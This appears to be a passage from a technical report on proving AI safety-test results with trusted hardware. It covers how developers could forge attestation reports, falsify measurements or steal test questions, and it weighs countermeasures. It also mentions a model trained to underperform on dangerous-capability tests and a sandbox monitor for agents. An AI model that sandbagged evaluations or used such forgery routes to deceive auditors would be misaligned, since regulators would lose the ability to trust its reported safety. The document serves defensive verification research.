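### The prototype and its claim about physical attackers

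Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE. They tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the same model outside the enclave and with a higher-precision version on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
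| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, mostly because it runs the model on a CPU. The introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but by the same prices that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave. The team expected GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and later measurements on such GPUs showed slowdowns of only a few per cent for language models.

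The team's threat model includes physical attackers who can take snapshots of memory. According to the paper, isolation and full-memory encryption "deny physical attackers (A2) access to data-in-use". WireTap and TEE.fail showed later that year that this is wrong on Intel and AMD servers. Intel (2025) and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, so the protocol relies on a protection that neither company promises.

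These attacks did not target Nitro, and Amazon keeps the Nitro machines in its own data centres. But Schnabl and colleagues also describe the protocol as compatible with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which a developer can run on its own servers.

### Double Blind Evals and KNOX

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on questions that Google was not allowed to see. The questions came from an unused part of AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests produced by the industry group MLCommons. The test ran in Google's cloud on a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, decrypted and scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

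In their threat model, the system fails only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, or if the chip's secrets leak. They also state that a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. But the TEE.fail attack recovered secrets from the memory of TDX servers without help from Intel.

In this test, Google made the model, ran the servers, and provided the service that signs and verifies the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's attestation service increases the trust placed in Google. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. The evaluators therefore had to rely on Google's honesty as well as on the hardware, though nothing suggests that Google cheated.

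Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, designed a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which regulators can check an AI system before its release. An AI agent works inside a TDX virtual machine with an H100, and a monitor blocks any action that breaks a policy drawn up in advance. The monitor records every action in a chain of hashes:

new value = hash(previous value, position in the sequence, hash of the action's record)

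Removing, changing or reordering an action changes the chain's final value, which a TDX quote covers. The regulator recomputes the chain, checks the CPU and GPU reports, compares the hash of the weights with that of the claimed model, and checks each permitted action against the policy. All this adds less than 1% to the running time.

Duddu and colleagues point out that anyone can compute a consistent chain for a made-up record, and that only the quote proves the record came from the TEE. A developer who can forge a quote can therefore invent the agent's entire history.

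KNOX treats the host's software as hostile but excludes physical attacks. Duddu and colleagues write that its security properties would apply once manufacturers defend against DDR5 interposers, and that side channels could expose weights and prompts. KNOX's threat model is the most accurate of the three, but these limits mean that it does not yet give a regulator much protection from a company that runs the sandbox on its own servers.

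### What the verifier would see

Attestation catches simple cheating when the hardware is sound. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that checks for harmful or false content. Verification caught all 10 of their attempts to change the guardrail program, all 100 to change the attestation report, and all 100 to change a reply.

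The same checks would catch the equivalent tricks in a safety test, but not the attacks on the hardware:

| What the developer does | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Changes the test program | a hash that does not match |
| Changes the signed report | an invalid signature |
| Publishes a different score | a score that does not match the report |
| Signs an invented report with a stolen key | a valid report with every expected value |
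| Runs other software under a false measurement | a valid report with every expected value |
| Reads the secret questions during a genuine test | a valid report with a correct score |

Nobody has published an attack on an actual AI audit of this kind. The cases below take attacks that researchers demonstrated on other software and apply them to the steps of Attestable Audits.

### A report for a test that never ran

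A developer with a stolen Intel Provisioning Certification Key can forge a report that contains the approved software's measurement, the hashes of the developer's model and the test, and a perfect score. The developer does not need to use a TEE or run the test.

The developer can get the hash of the test even though the auditor keeps the questions secret. If the auditor has used the test before, the hash is already in the public log. If the test is new, the developer can forge the attestation report in step 1 and put its own public key in it. The auditor checks the report, finds nothing wrong, and encrypts the questions with that key. The developer can then read the questions, compute the hash and forge the final report. A dishonest cloud provider could use the same method on the developer to obtain the weights.

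Stealing an Intel key requires physical access to one server and control of its operating system. That server does not have to be the one that supposedly runs the test. The developer does not even have to own it, since they could buy a forged report from someone else.

On AMD's Milan processors, an attacker who controls the server's software and firmware chip can steal the root seed without opening the case. Shen and Qin have published the source code for the whole attack, so others don't have to rediscover it. An attacker with the root seed can misreport a Milan platform's firmware version, although Trask and colleagues write that a platform cannot do this because the signing key depends on that version.

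A forged audit also affects later reports. When the second TEE serves the model to the public, it copies the audit report from the log into new reports. Those reports are genuine and the model's hash matches, so users would have no way to notice that the audit score is false.

### Changed software under an approved measurement

Attestable Audits protects the test with two hashes. The processor measures the public software image, and that image then hashes the test program it receives. A developer can therefore fake a score without changing the test program, by replacing the image with one that reports the correct hashes and whatever score the developer chooses.

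Normally the measurement would reveal the replacement, but DDRop can falsify it on TDX, and Battering RAM, Mior and Fabricked can falsify it on SEV-SNP. The public log does not help detect this, because the false measurement matches the one anyone would get by building the approved image.

With the debug-mode attacks in DDRop and Mior, the developer could instead run the approved software and change the score in memory before the TEE reports it.

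These attacks require control of the hypervisor, and DDRop, Mior and Fabricked also require control of the BIOS. A developer controls both on its own servers, as does a cloud provider. A developer that rents a virtual machine controls neither, so it would need help from someone at the cloud provider.

### Leaked questions and leaked weights

An attacker who records the encrypted uploads and later reads the private key that the TEE generated in step 1 from memory can decrypt the model, the test program and the questions. The leaked key does not let the attacker change the score, because the hardware signs the score directly. In KNOX, the virtual machine also signs individual records with its own key. An attacker who read that key could sign false records, but would still need a valid quote for the complete history.

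A developer that hosts the test already has the weights, but it can steal the test questions. TDXRay reconstructed most of the text in users' prompts from a language model's memory accesses, using only software on the host. If a cloud provider or an evaluator hosts the test, it could steal the weights as they pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU.

Leaked questions are valuable because a developer can train on them, and this already happens without any attack on a TEE. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of 31 models. Another study they cite found that the effect on scores grew with the amount of leaked data and the size of the model.

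If an attack leaked the test questions, the verifier would still see a correctly computed and reported score, both for the run in which they leaked and for a later model trained on them. Running the test again would expose a forged score, but not one inflated by training on the questions, because the model would do just as well the second time. To detect the inflation, the auditor would have to write new questions.

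### Who holds the hardware

The danger of each attack depends on who has physical access to the server and what that party wants.

| | Developer's own servers | Independent cloud | Evaluator's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access | the developer | the cloud provider | the evaluator |
| Would a false score benefit them? | yes | usually not | usually not |
| What they could steal | secret questions | weights and questions | weights |

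The developer's own servers are the worst place to run the test if the regulator's main concern is a dishonest developer. The developer has the strongest motive to mislead, and there it can fit an interposer, modify the BIOS and repeat an attack unobserved until it works.

An independent cloud provider has little reason to improve a customer's score, and it could lose business if someone caught it cheating. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people who use TEEs must make sure they trust their cloud provider. That trust is harder to justify if the provider has invested in the developer. When the provider and the developer are the same company, as in the Google test, the cloud servers belong to the developer.

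Renting a cloud server does not by itself prevent forgery. A developer could steal a key from a machine in its own office and claim the report came from the cloud, so the regulator has to accept reports only from processors it knows belong to the cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers recommend a similar restriction for blockchain networks, where an unknown party should need further permission before the network trusts its machine.

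If the hardware is on the evaluator's premises, the developer cannot reach it, but the evaluator can attack the encryption that protects the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. TEEs were supposed to make it acceptable to host the weights with an evaluator by keeping them encrypted, but cheap interposers give developers a good reason to refuse.

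The problem is hardest between governments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how countries could check evaluations of each other's models. They described the TEE method as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state. Their alternatives include on-site inspectors and a data centre that both sides trust, though each country may find it hard to confirm that the other has brought the right model there.

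*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including inference inside a TEE, and found none adequate when a highly capable state operates the model. Doubts about TEEs now extend to operators with far fewer resources than a state, because the TEE.fail attack used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

### How much a valid report should change a regulator's mind

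Bayes' rule shows how these differences affect the value of a report. Let p be the regulator's belief in the claim before seeing the report, t the chance of a valid report if the claim is true, and f the chance of a valid report if the claim is false. The claim here is only that the stated model got the stated score on the stated test. After a valid report, the regulator's belief should be:

belief = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

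Suppose the regulator starts out 70% confident, and an honest developer gets a valid report 99% of the time. If a developer with a false claim has a 10% chance of producing a valid report, then

- p × t = 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693
- (1 − p) × f = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030
- belief = 0.693 / 0.723 = 95.9%.

The table gives the results for other values of f, and for a more sceptical regulator who starts at 30%.

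| Chance of a valid report for a false claim | Belief, starting from 70% | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 95.9% | 80.9% |
| 50% | 82.2% | 45.9% |

These values of f are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A reader who saw only the cryptography would assume an f close to 0.1%. On a developer's own servers, f depends on whether a developer with a false claim would be willing and able to attack the hardware, which a regulator can't learn from the report. If f is 50%, a sceptical regulator should still think the claim is more likely false than true, even though every check succeeded.

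Small improvements in the honest case change the answer much less than reducing f does. When f is 50%, raising t from 99% to 100% moves the answer only from 82.2% to 82.4%, while reducing f to 10% moves it to 95.9%.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can choose which to trust. If a cheat had an independent 10% chance of fooling each of two TEEs, it would have a 1% chance of fooling both, and two valid reports would raise a 70% belief to 99.6%. But the chances are not independent when one developer owns both machines, since TEE.fail and DDRop each work on Intel and AMD servers. Schnabl and colleagues also point out that a second TEE gives an attacker another place to steal the weights or the questions.

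### Old results after a break

When researchers disclose a new attack, f rises even for old reports, though this does not make their claims false. A regulator who raises their estimate of f from 0.1% to 50% should lower their belief in the claim from 99.96% to 82.2%.

Attested results produced before an attack was disclosed are also open to doubt. The weakness that Shen and Qin used has been in Milan processors since AMD made them, and someone else could have found it before the attack became public in May 2026. A developer that discovered an attack on its own would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

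A transparency log helps show when a report was signed. Suppose a developer now presents an SEV-SNP report from a Milan server for a test supposedly run in 2024. If no log recorded the report at the time, the developer could have stolen the root seed last week and used it to sign a report for the 2024 firmware. A nonce would not rule this out for a reader who did not send it.

If the log shows that the report existed in 2024, the developer cannot have forged it with the code published in 2026. The developer could still have forged it with the voltage attack that researchers published in 2021 against the same processors.

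If Intel revokes a stolen key, verifiers will reject everything that key certified, including genuine results from before the theft. Verifiers could use a log to identify those earlier results only if someone knew when the theft took place.

The best remedy is to run the test again. The old report contains the model's hash, so if the developer kept the weights, the regulator can check that the new test uses the same ones. If a software flaw such as Fabricked put the old result in doubt, rerunning the test on a patched machine is enough. If the concern is an interposer, another run on the developer's own servers proves little, and the test should move to hardware the developer does not control.

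Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could repeat only part of the work, or rerun the test through the model's public interface. The second score does not have to match the first exactly. In the prototype, the same quantised model got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in three set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model chooses words. Before seeing the new score, a regulator should decide how large a difference would be suspicious.

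### The value of attestation against honest mistakes

A safety result can be false by mistake. An employee might test last month's version of the model, mix up two results, or release a version that nobody audited. Schnabl and colleagues note that their protocol prevents such mistakes because the hashes would not match. The attacks on TEEs hardly affect this protection, since they require deliberate steps such as fitting an interposer.

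This already improves on common practice. Ansari found that the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google did not cryptographically sign their results, so readers have to trust that the developer reported them honestly and completely.

The calculation can separate mistakes from lies. Keep the regulator's 70% starting belief, and suppose that of the remaining 30%, 25 points are honest mistakes and 5 are deception. A mistake produces a valid report 0.1% of the time and a deception 50% of the time. The belief after a valid report is then

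0.693 / (0.693 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 96.5%.

If the proportions are reversed, with 5 points of mistakes and 25 of deception, the answer is 84.7%. The same report from the same hardware is therefore much stronger evidence for a regulator who mostly worries about carelessness than for one who mostly worries about deception.

Attestation does not catch mistakes in the agreed test. A bug in the scoring program would produce a wrong score even on sound hardware, and every hash would still match. For a similar reason, Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as a proof of safety. The content filter in their experiments caught only 54% of unsafe material, and a user would have received a valid proof that the filter had run even when it missed something.

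## Vendor positions and countermeasures

Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its hardware will resist physical attacks by the hardware's owner, which a regulator needs if the owner might try to deceive it. Both companies published notices on October 28, 2025, the day TEE.fail, an attack by Chuang and colleagues, became public. AMD wrote that it plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel wrote that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement", which it had made about WireTap and Battering RAM.

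Intel also leaves side channels to programmers, and its notice on the attack by Hornetz and colleagues refers them to its coding advice.

In its white paper on the H100, NVIDIA treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. But it also relies on the CPU to protect the DDR bus from interposers, a protection that Intel and AMD don't promise.

### The dispute over scope

Many security researchers object to vendors excluding physical attacks from their threat models. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks need physical access but calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. Intel (2026) supports their reading in its advertising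 when it promises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads in the *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*.

The chip makers also have a reasonable case. Full protection for a server's memory would be expensive, and most customers rent machines in guarded buildings from companies that would lose business if they were caught tampering. A TEE still protects those customers against a hacked hypervisor or an administrator working remotely. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) add that memory encryption defeats some physical attacks, such as removing memory modules and reading them elsewhere. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argued that a CPU can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat, and that doing so takes anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks keep their keys.

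The exclusion suits a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the hospital chose the company and can judge its reputation. The hospital's patients can't confirm which cloud it uses, so they are in a weaker position. The exclusion makes least sense when the operator is a stranger or has a motive to cheat, as the developer in the safety-test example does. Both conditions can occur on blockchains, and according to Allen and colleagues, trusted computing now helps build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

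The argument from cost has also weakened. The Hacker News reports that the DDRop team is releasing its board designs, firmware and attack code.

AMD does not apply its exclusion of physical attacks consistently. BadRAM normally requires physical access, yet AMD released firmware against it. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD also advises customers to buy memory modules with locked configuration chips and to follow good physical security practices. AMD has also fixed a Secure Processor flaw that it considers out of scope. But it plans no countermeasures for Battering RAM, which creates the same memory aliases as BadRAM, but after start-up. Regulators therefore learn more by checking whether a fix exists than whether an attack is in scope.

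### Restoring freshness to memory

The Battering RAM team told The Hacker News that stopping the attack would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. The counter tree in early SGX would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail because repeated data would no longer produce repeated ciphertext, and it would defeat Battering RAM and DDRop because the processor would reject old data.

The tree would take up an extra 25% of memory and slow down reads. One terabyte contains 2^34 64-byte lines, so the tree would need eleven levels to get down to two counters. If none of the counters is in the cache, a single read could require up to eleven more. A processor would normally have many of them cached, so the average number of extra reads would be much lower.

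*SecDDR*, a 2022 proposal for secure memory, avoids the need for an integrity tree by putting a small amount of security logic in the memory module. In simulations, it ran within 1% of the speed of encryption-only memory and on average 18.8% faster than memory with an integrity tree. It targets replayed and dropped writes, so attacks that only compare ciphertexts would need a separate countermeasure. Operators would have to buy new processors and memory modules.

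A chip maker could also restore freshness only for the data that attestation depends on. A page table uses 8 bytes to describe each 4,096-byte page, so the page tables for one terabyte of memory take up about 2 GB, and a counter tree for them would need another 0.5 GB. Protecting the page tables would block the method DDRop uses to forge a measurement, but an attacker could still drop writes to ordinary data, including the count of dangerous answers in a safety test.

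For existing servers, TEE.fail suggests a software change, according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments under Schneier's post. The program places a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, next to every 64 bits of sensitive data. Each 16-byte block then holds 8 bytes of data, so the protected data take up twice as much memory. The counter prevents repeated ciphertexts but does not stop DDRop, because an old block still decrypts correctly, with its old counter inside.

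Better memory encryption does not stop attacks inside the processor. CacheWarp discarded writes before they left the cache, so a counter in memory would not have changed and could not have revealed the loss. Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from machines that had the full counter tree.

### Firmware fixes and revocation

Firmware updates are cheaper than new hardware and work on servers already in use. They can sometimes repair even a flaw in a processor's permanent code. In CVE-2024-56161, that code did not properly check the signatures on microcode updates, so an administrator could load malicious microcode and expose a confidential VM. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and sent server makers new firmware. Software in a confidential VM can confirm the fix from the VM's attestation report.

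New flaws keep appearing. On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) released TDX module updates to address flaws it rated as high severity. In one of them, the module did not properly authenticate a request. *Mior* describes its attack as corrupting the Infinity Fabric's routing "yet again", after the earlier Fabricked attack.

Intel claims in its security report that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. A regulator should not choose a processor on that basis, because the count depends on how hard people looked for flaws and what each company reported. It also leaves out interposer attacks, which work on both companies' servers.

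Revocation covers only keys that the chip maker knows are stolen, so it does nothing against DDRop.

### Sealed enclosures and flexHEG

Another approach is to block physical access to the memory bus. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI chips under the name flexHEG. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with all its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves and could sign statements about it.

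If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit would work independently of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

A developer whose machine sits in an enclosure with a tamper alarm could prove that a model reached a given score on a safety test without revealing the model. To place an interposer between the chip and its memory, an attacker would have to open the enclosure without setting off the alarm. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks even by governments, which is much harder than resisting a technician who has a $159 circuit and a few minutes of access.

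An enclosure does not correct faults in the chips inside it. The guarantee processor would run firmware, and the attacks on AMD's Secure Processor show that even a small trusted core can be compromised. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every party can inspect it. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could disable the AI chip unless the owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months. Someone would also have to monitor the factories, because a chip that leaves the factory with a hidden weakness would pass every later inspection.

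Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also warn that developers might train a model to underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which the enclosure would not prevent.

Chip makers already sell some tamper-resistant hardware. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. These chips appear to be from AMD's reprogrammable Versal line, not its EPYC server processors. Protecting the silicon also would not stop an interposer, which sits outside the chip.

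### Connections relayed to another machine

If the hardware can't resist its owner, the verifier needs to know who the owner is, which an ordinary attestation report does not show.

In attested TLS, a server sends attestation evidence while setting up an encrypted connection, and the client checks the evidence before sending any data. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

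The problem affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One of the flaws has a CVE number and a high severity rating. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group is using formal verification to improve the protocol.

Relaying makes physical attacks more useful because an attacker who can divert a guarded data centre's clients to a compromised server in their own building doesn't need to reach the data centre's servers. In the safety-test example, an auditor might believe it is sending secret questions to a cloud server when they are going to a machine in the developer's office. A published score is less exposed to relaying because readers check the signed report itself, not a connection.

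### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues address the question of where a machine is located by adding a second signature, from the data centre. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software the machine started and signs the record. Under their scheme, the cloud provider certifies the TPM's key and so vouches for the machine's physical security.

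In outline, it works like this:

1. The confidential VM obtains a TDX quote, which the chip maker's keys certify.
2. It also obtains a signed record from the TPM, or from the virtual TPM that the cloud gives each VM.
3. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements in the two records. For example, both cover the virtual firmware, the operating system kernel and the applications.
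4. If they do not match, the verifier concludes that the two records may come from different machines and rejects them.

Step 3 is meant to stop a developer from pairing a quote from its own server with a TPM record from a rented one. Matching the firmware alone would not prevent this, because some measurements are the same on many machines. On a server that the customer rents without the cloud's own hypervisor, the scheme also measures the hypervisor, and the TPM will sign only if the server started the approved hypervisor. This also makes attacks from the host's software harder.

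Rezabek and colleagues built the scheme on TDX servers in Google's cloud and report that its overheads are practical. They also give a formal proof that it resists relaying even when the host's software is hostile. The scheme does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for software loaded after startup, and it needs cloud providers to issue the certificates.

The scheme assumes that the data centre is honest. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that a provider that attacked its own servers would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain. The argument is much weaker when the provider also developed the model, and it does not cover a dishonest technician or a government that compels access. If someone breaks the link to the TPM, the verifier has only an ordinary attestation report.

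### Running the test on several makers' hardware

A regulator can also require matching reports from several vendors' TEEs, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested. This makes it harder to fake a score but easier to steal the weights and the questions.

Suppose each of k machines has an independent chance f of producing a false report and an independent chance c of leaking its secrets:

chance of accepting a false score = f^k

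chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − c)^k

With both f and c at 10%, the results are:

| Machines | False score accepted | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The amount of computing grows with the number of machines. The figures for false scores are also optimistic, because one developer's machines share weaknesses and would probably all use NVIDIA GPUs. The method works best with public questions and an openly available model, because then there is nothing to steal. For a secret model, the method makes sense only if different parties hold the machines.

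### Sharing custody of the machine

The developer or the evaluator could attack a server that it held alone, so the two could agree that neither is ever alone with it. They would inspect the server together, seal it, and watch it until the developer had erased the weights.

The supervision would have to be continuous, since fitting a DDRop interposer takes only minutes. The inspection would have to cover the memory modules, because De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer or swap a module before the server arrives. Neither side should have administrator access during the test, because an administrator could use the software attacks. The evaluator should record the processor's identity so the developer can't substitute a report signed with a key from another machine.

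This requires staff time and travel but no new technology. It suits an occasional, important test better than one that a developer runs every week.

### Repeating a random sample

Supervising every run may be impractical, but a regulator can have a few of the questions rerun on a machine it trusts. The regulator chooses these questions at random, after the developer has published a hash of the model and a separate hash of each answer. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could answer those questions honestly and falsify the rest. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* reports only an overall score, so it would also have to record individual answers.

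If the developer has falsified a share x of the answers and the regulator repeats n of them, the chance of missing every false answer is at most

(1 − x)^n

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of 1,000 questions and the developer wants to report 95%. The developer has to falsify at least 50 answers, so x, the share of answers falsified, is 5%. If the regulator repeats 60 questions, which is 6% of the work, the chance of missing all the false answers is at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The exact figure is 4.2%, because the regulator never picks the same question twice.

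| Answers falsified | 20 repeated | 60 repeated | 300 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 4.6% | below 0.0001% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.2% | below 0.0001% |

The table gives the maximum probability that the falsification goes undetected. Large falsifications are easy to catch, but a developer that needs only one more percentage point has a better than even chance of escaping detection when 60 items are sampled.

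Sampling can make up for weak hardware. For example, suppose the sceptical regulator starts 30% confident in a developer's claim, and the developer has a 50% chance of forging a report if the claim is false. A valid report alone raises the regulator's confidence to 45.9%. If the developer must falsify at least 5% of the answers to support a false claim, also checking 60 repeated answers cuts the chance that the claim passes from 50% to 2.3%. If all 60 match, the regulator's confidence rises to 94.9%.

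This calculation assumes that an honest answer always comes out the same when it is rerun. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the developer would have to fix the random numbers, and even then different chips can round differently. Suppose 2% of honest answers change anyway. In a sample of 300, the regulator should then expect about 6 mismatches from an honest developer and about 21 from one that falsified 5% of its answers. The regulator can still tell them apart if it uses the larger sample and sets a threshold in advance.

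The second machine also needs the weights, so a developer may object to sampling for the same reasons it objects to a full test elsewhere.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need for a second machine and for trusted hardware. The developer's computer produces a proof that a given answer came from running a given model on a given question, and anyone can check the proof. According to Allen and colleagues, checking it usually takes far less work than repeating the computation. They also note that people often call these proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are only short. A short proof might reveal something about its inputs, so a developer with secret weights needs a zero-knowledge proof, which does not.

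Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take more than ten days, and a larger model would take longer.

Sampling would reduce the proving time. The developer could publish hashes of the weights and all 1,000 answers, and then prove only the 60 that the regulator picks. At zkLLM's speed, this would take 15 hours. The 4.6% limit on undetected falsification would still apply, and the weights would never leave the developer's computers. An interposer or a stolen attestation key would not help a dishonest developer, because the proof does not depend on the hardware.

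The questions would be less protected than in a TEE. The developer's computer needs them to produce the answers and proofs, so the developer could read every question, and the auditor could not safely reuse them.
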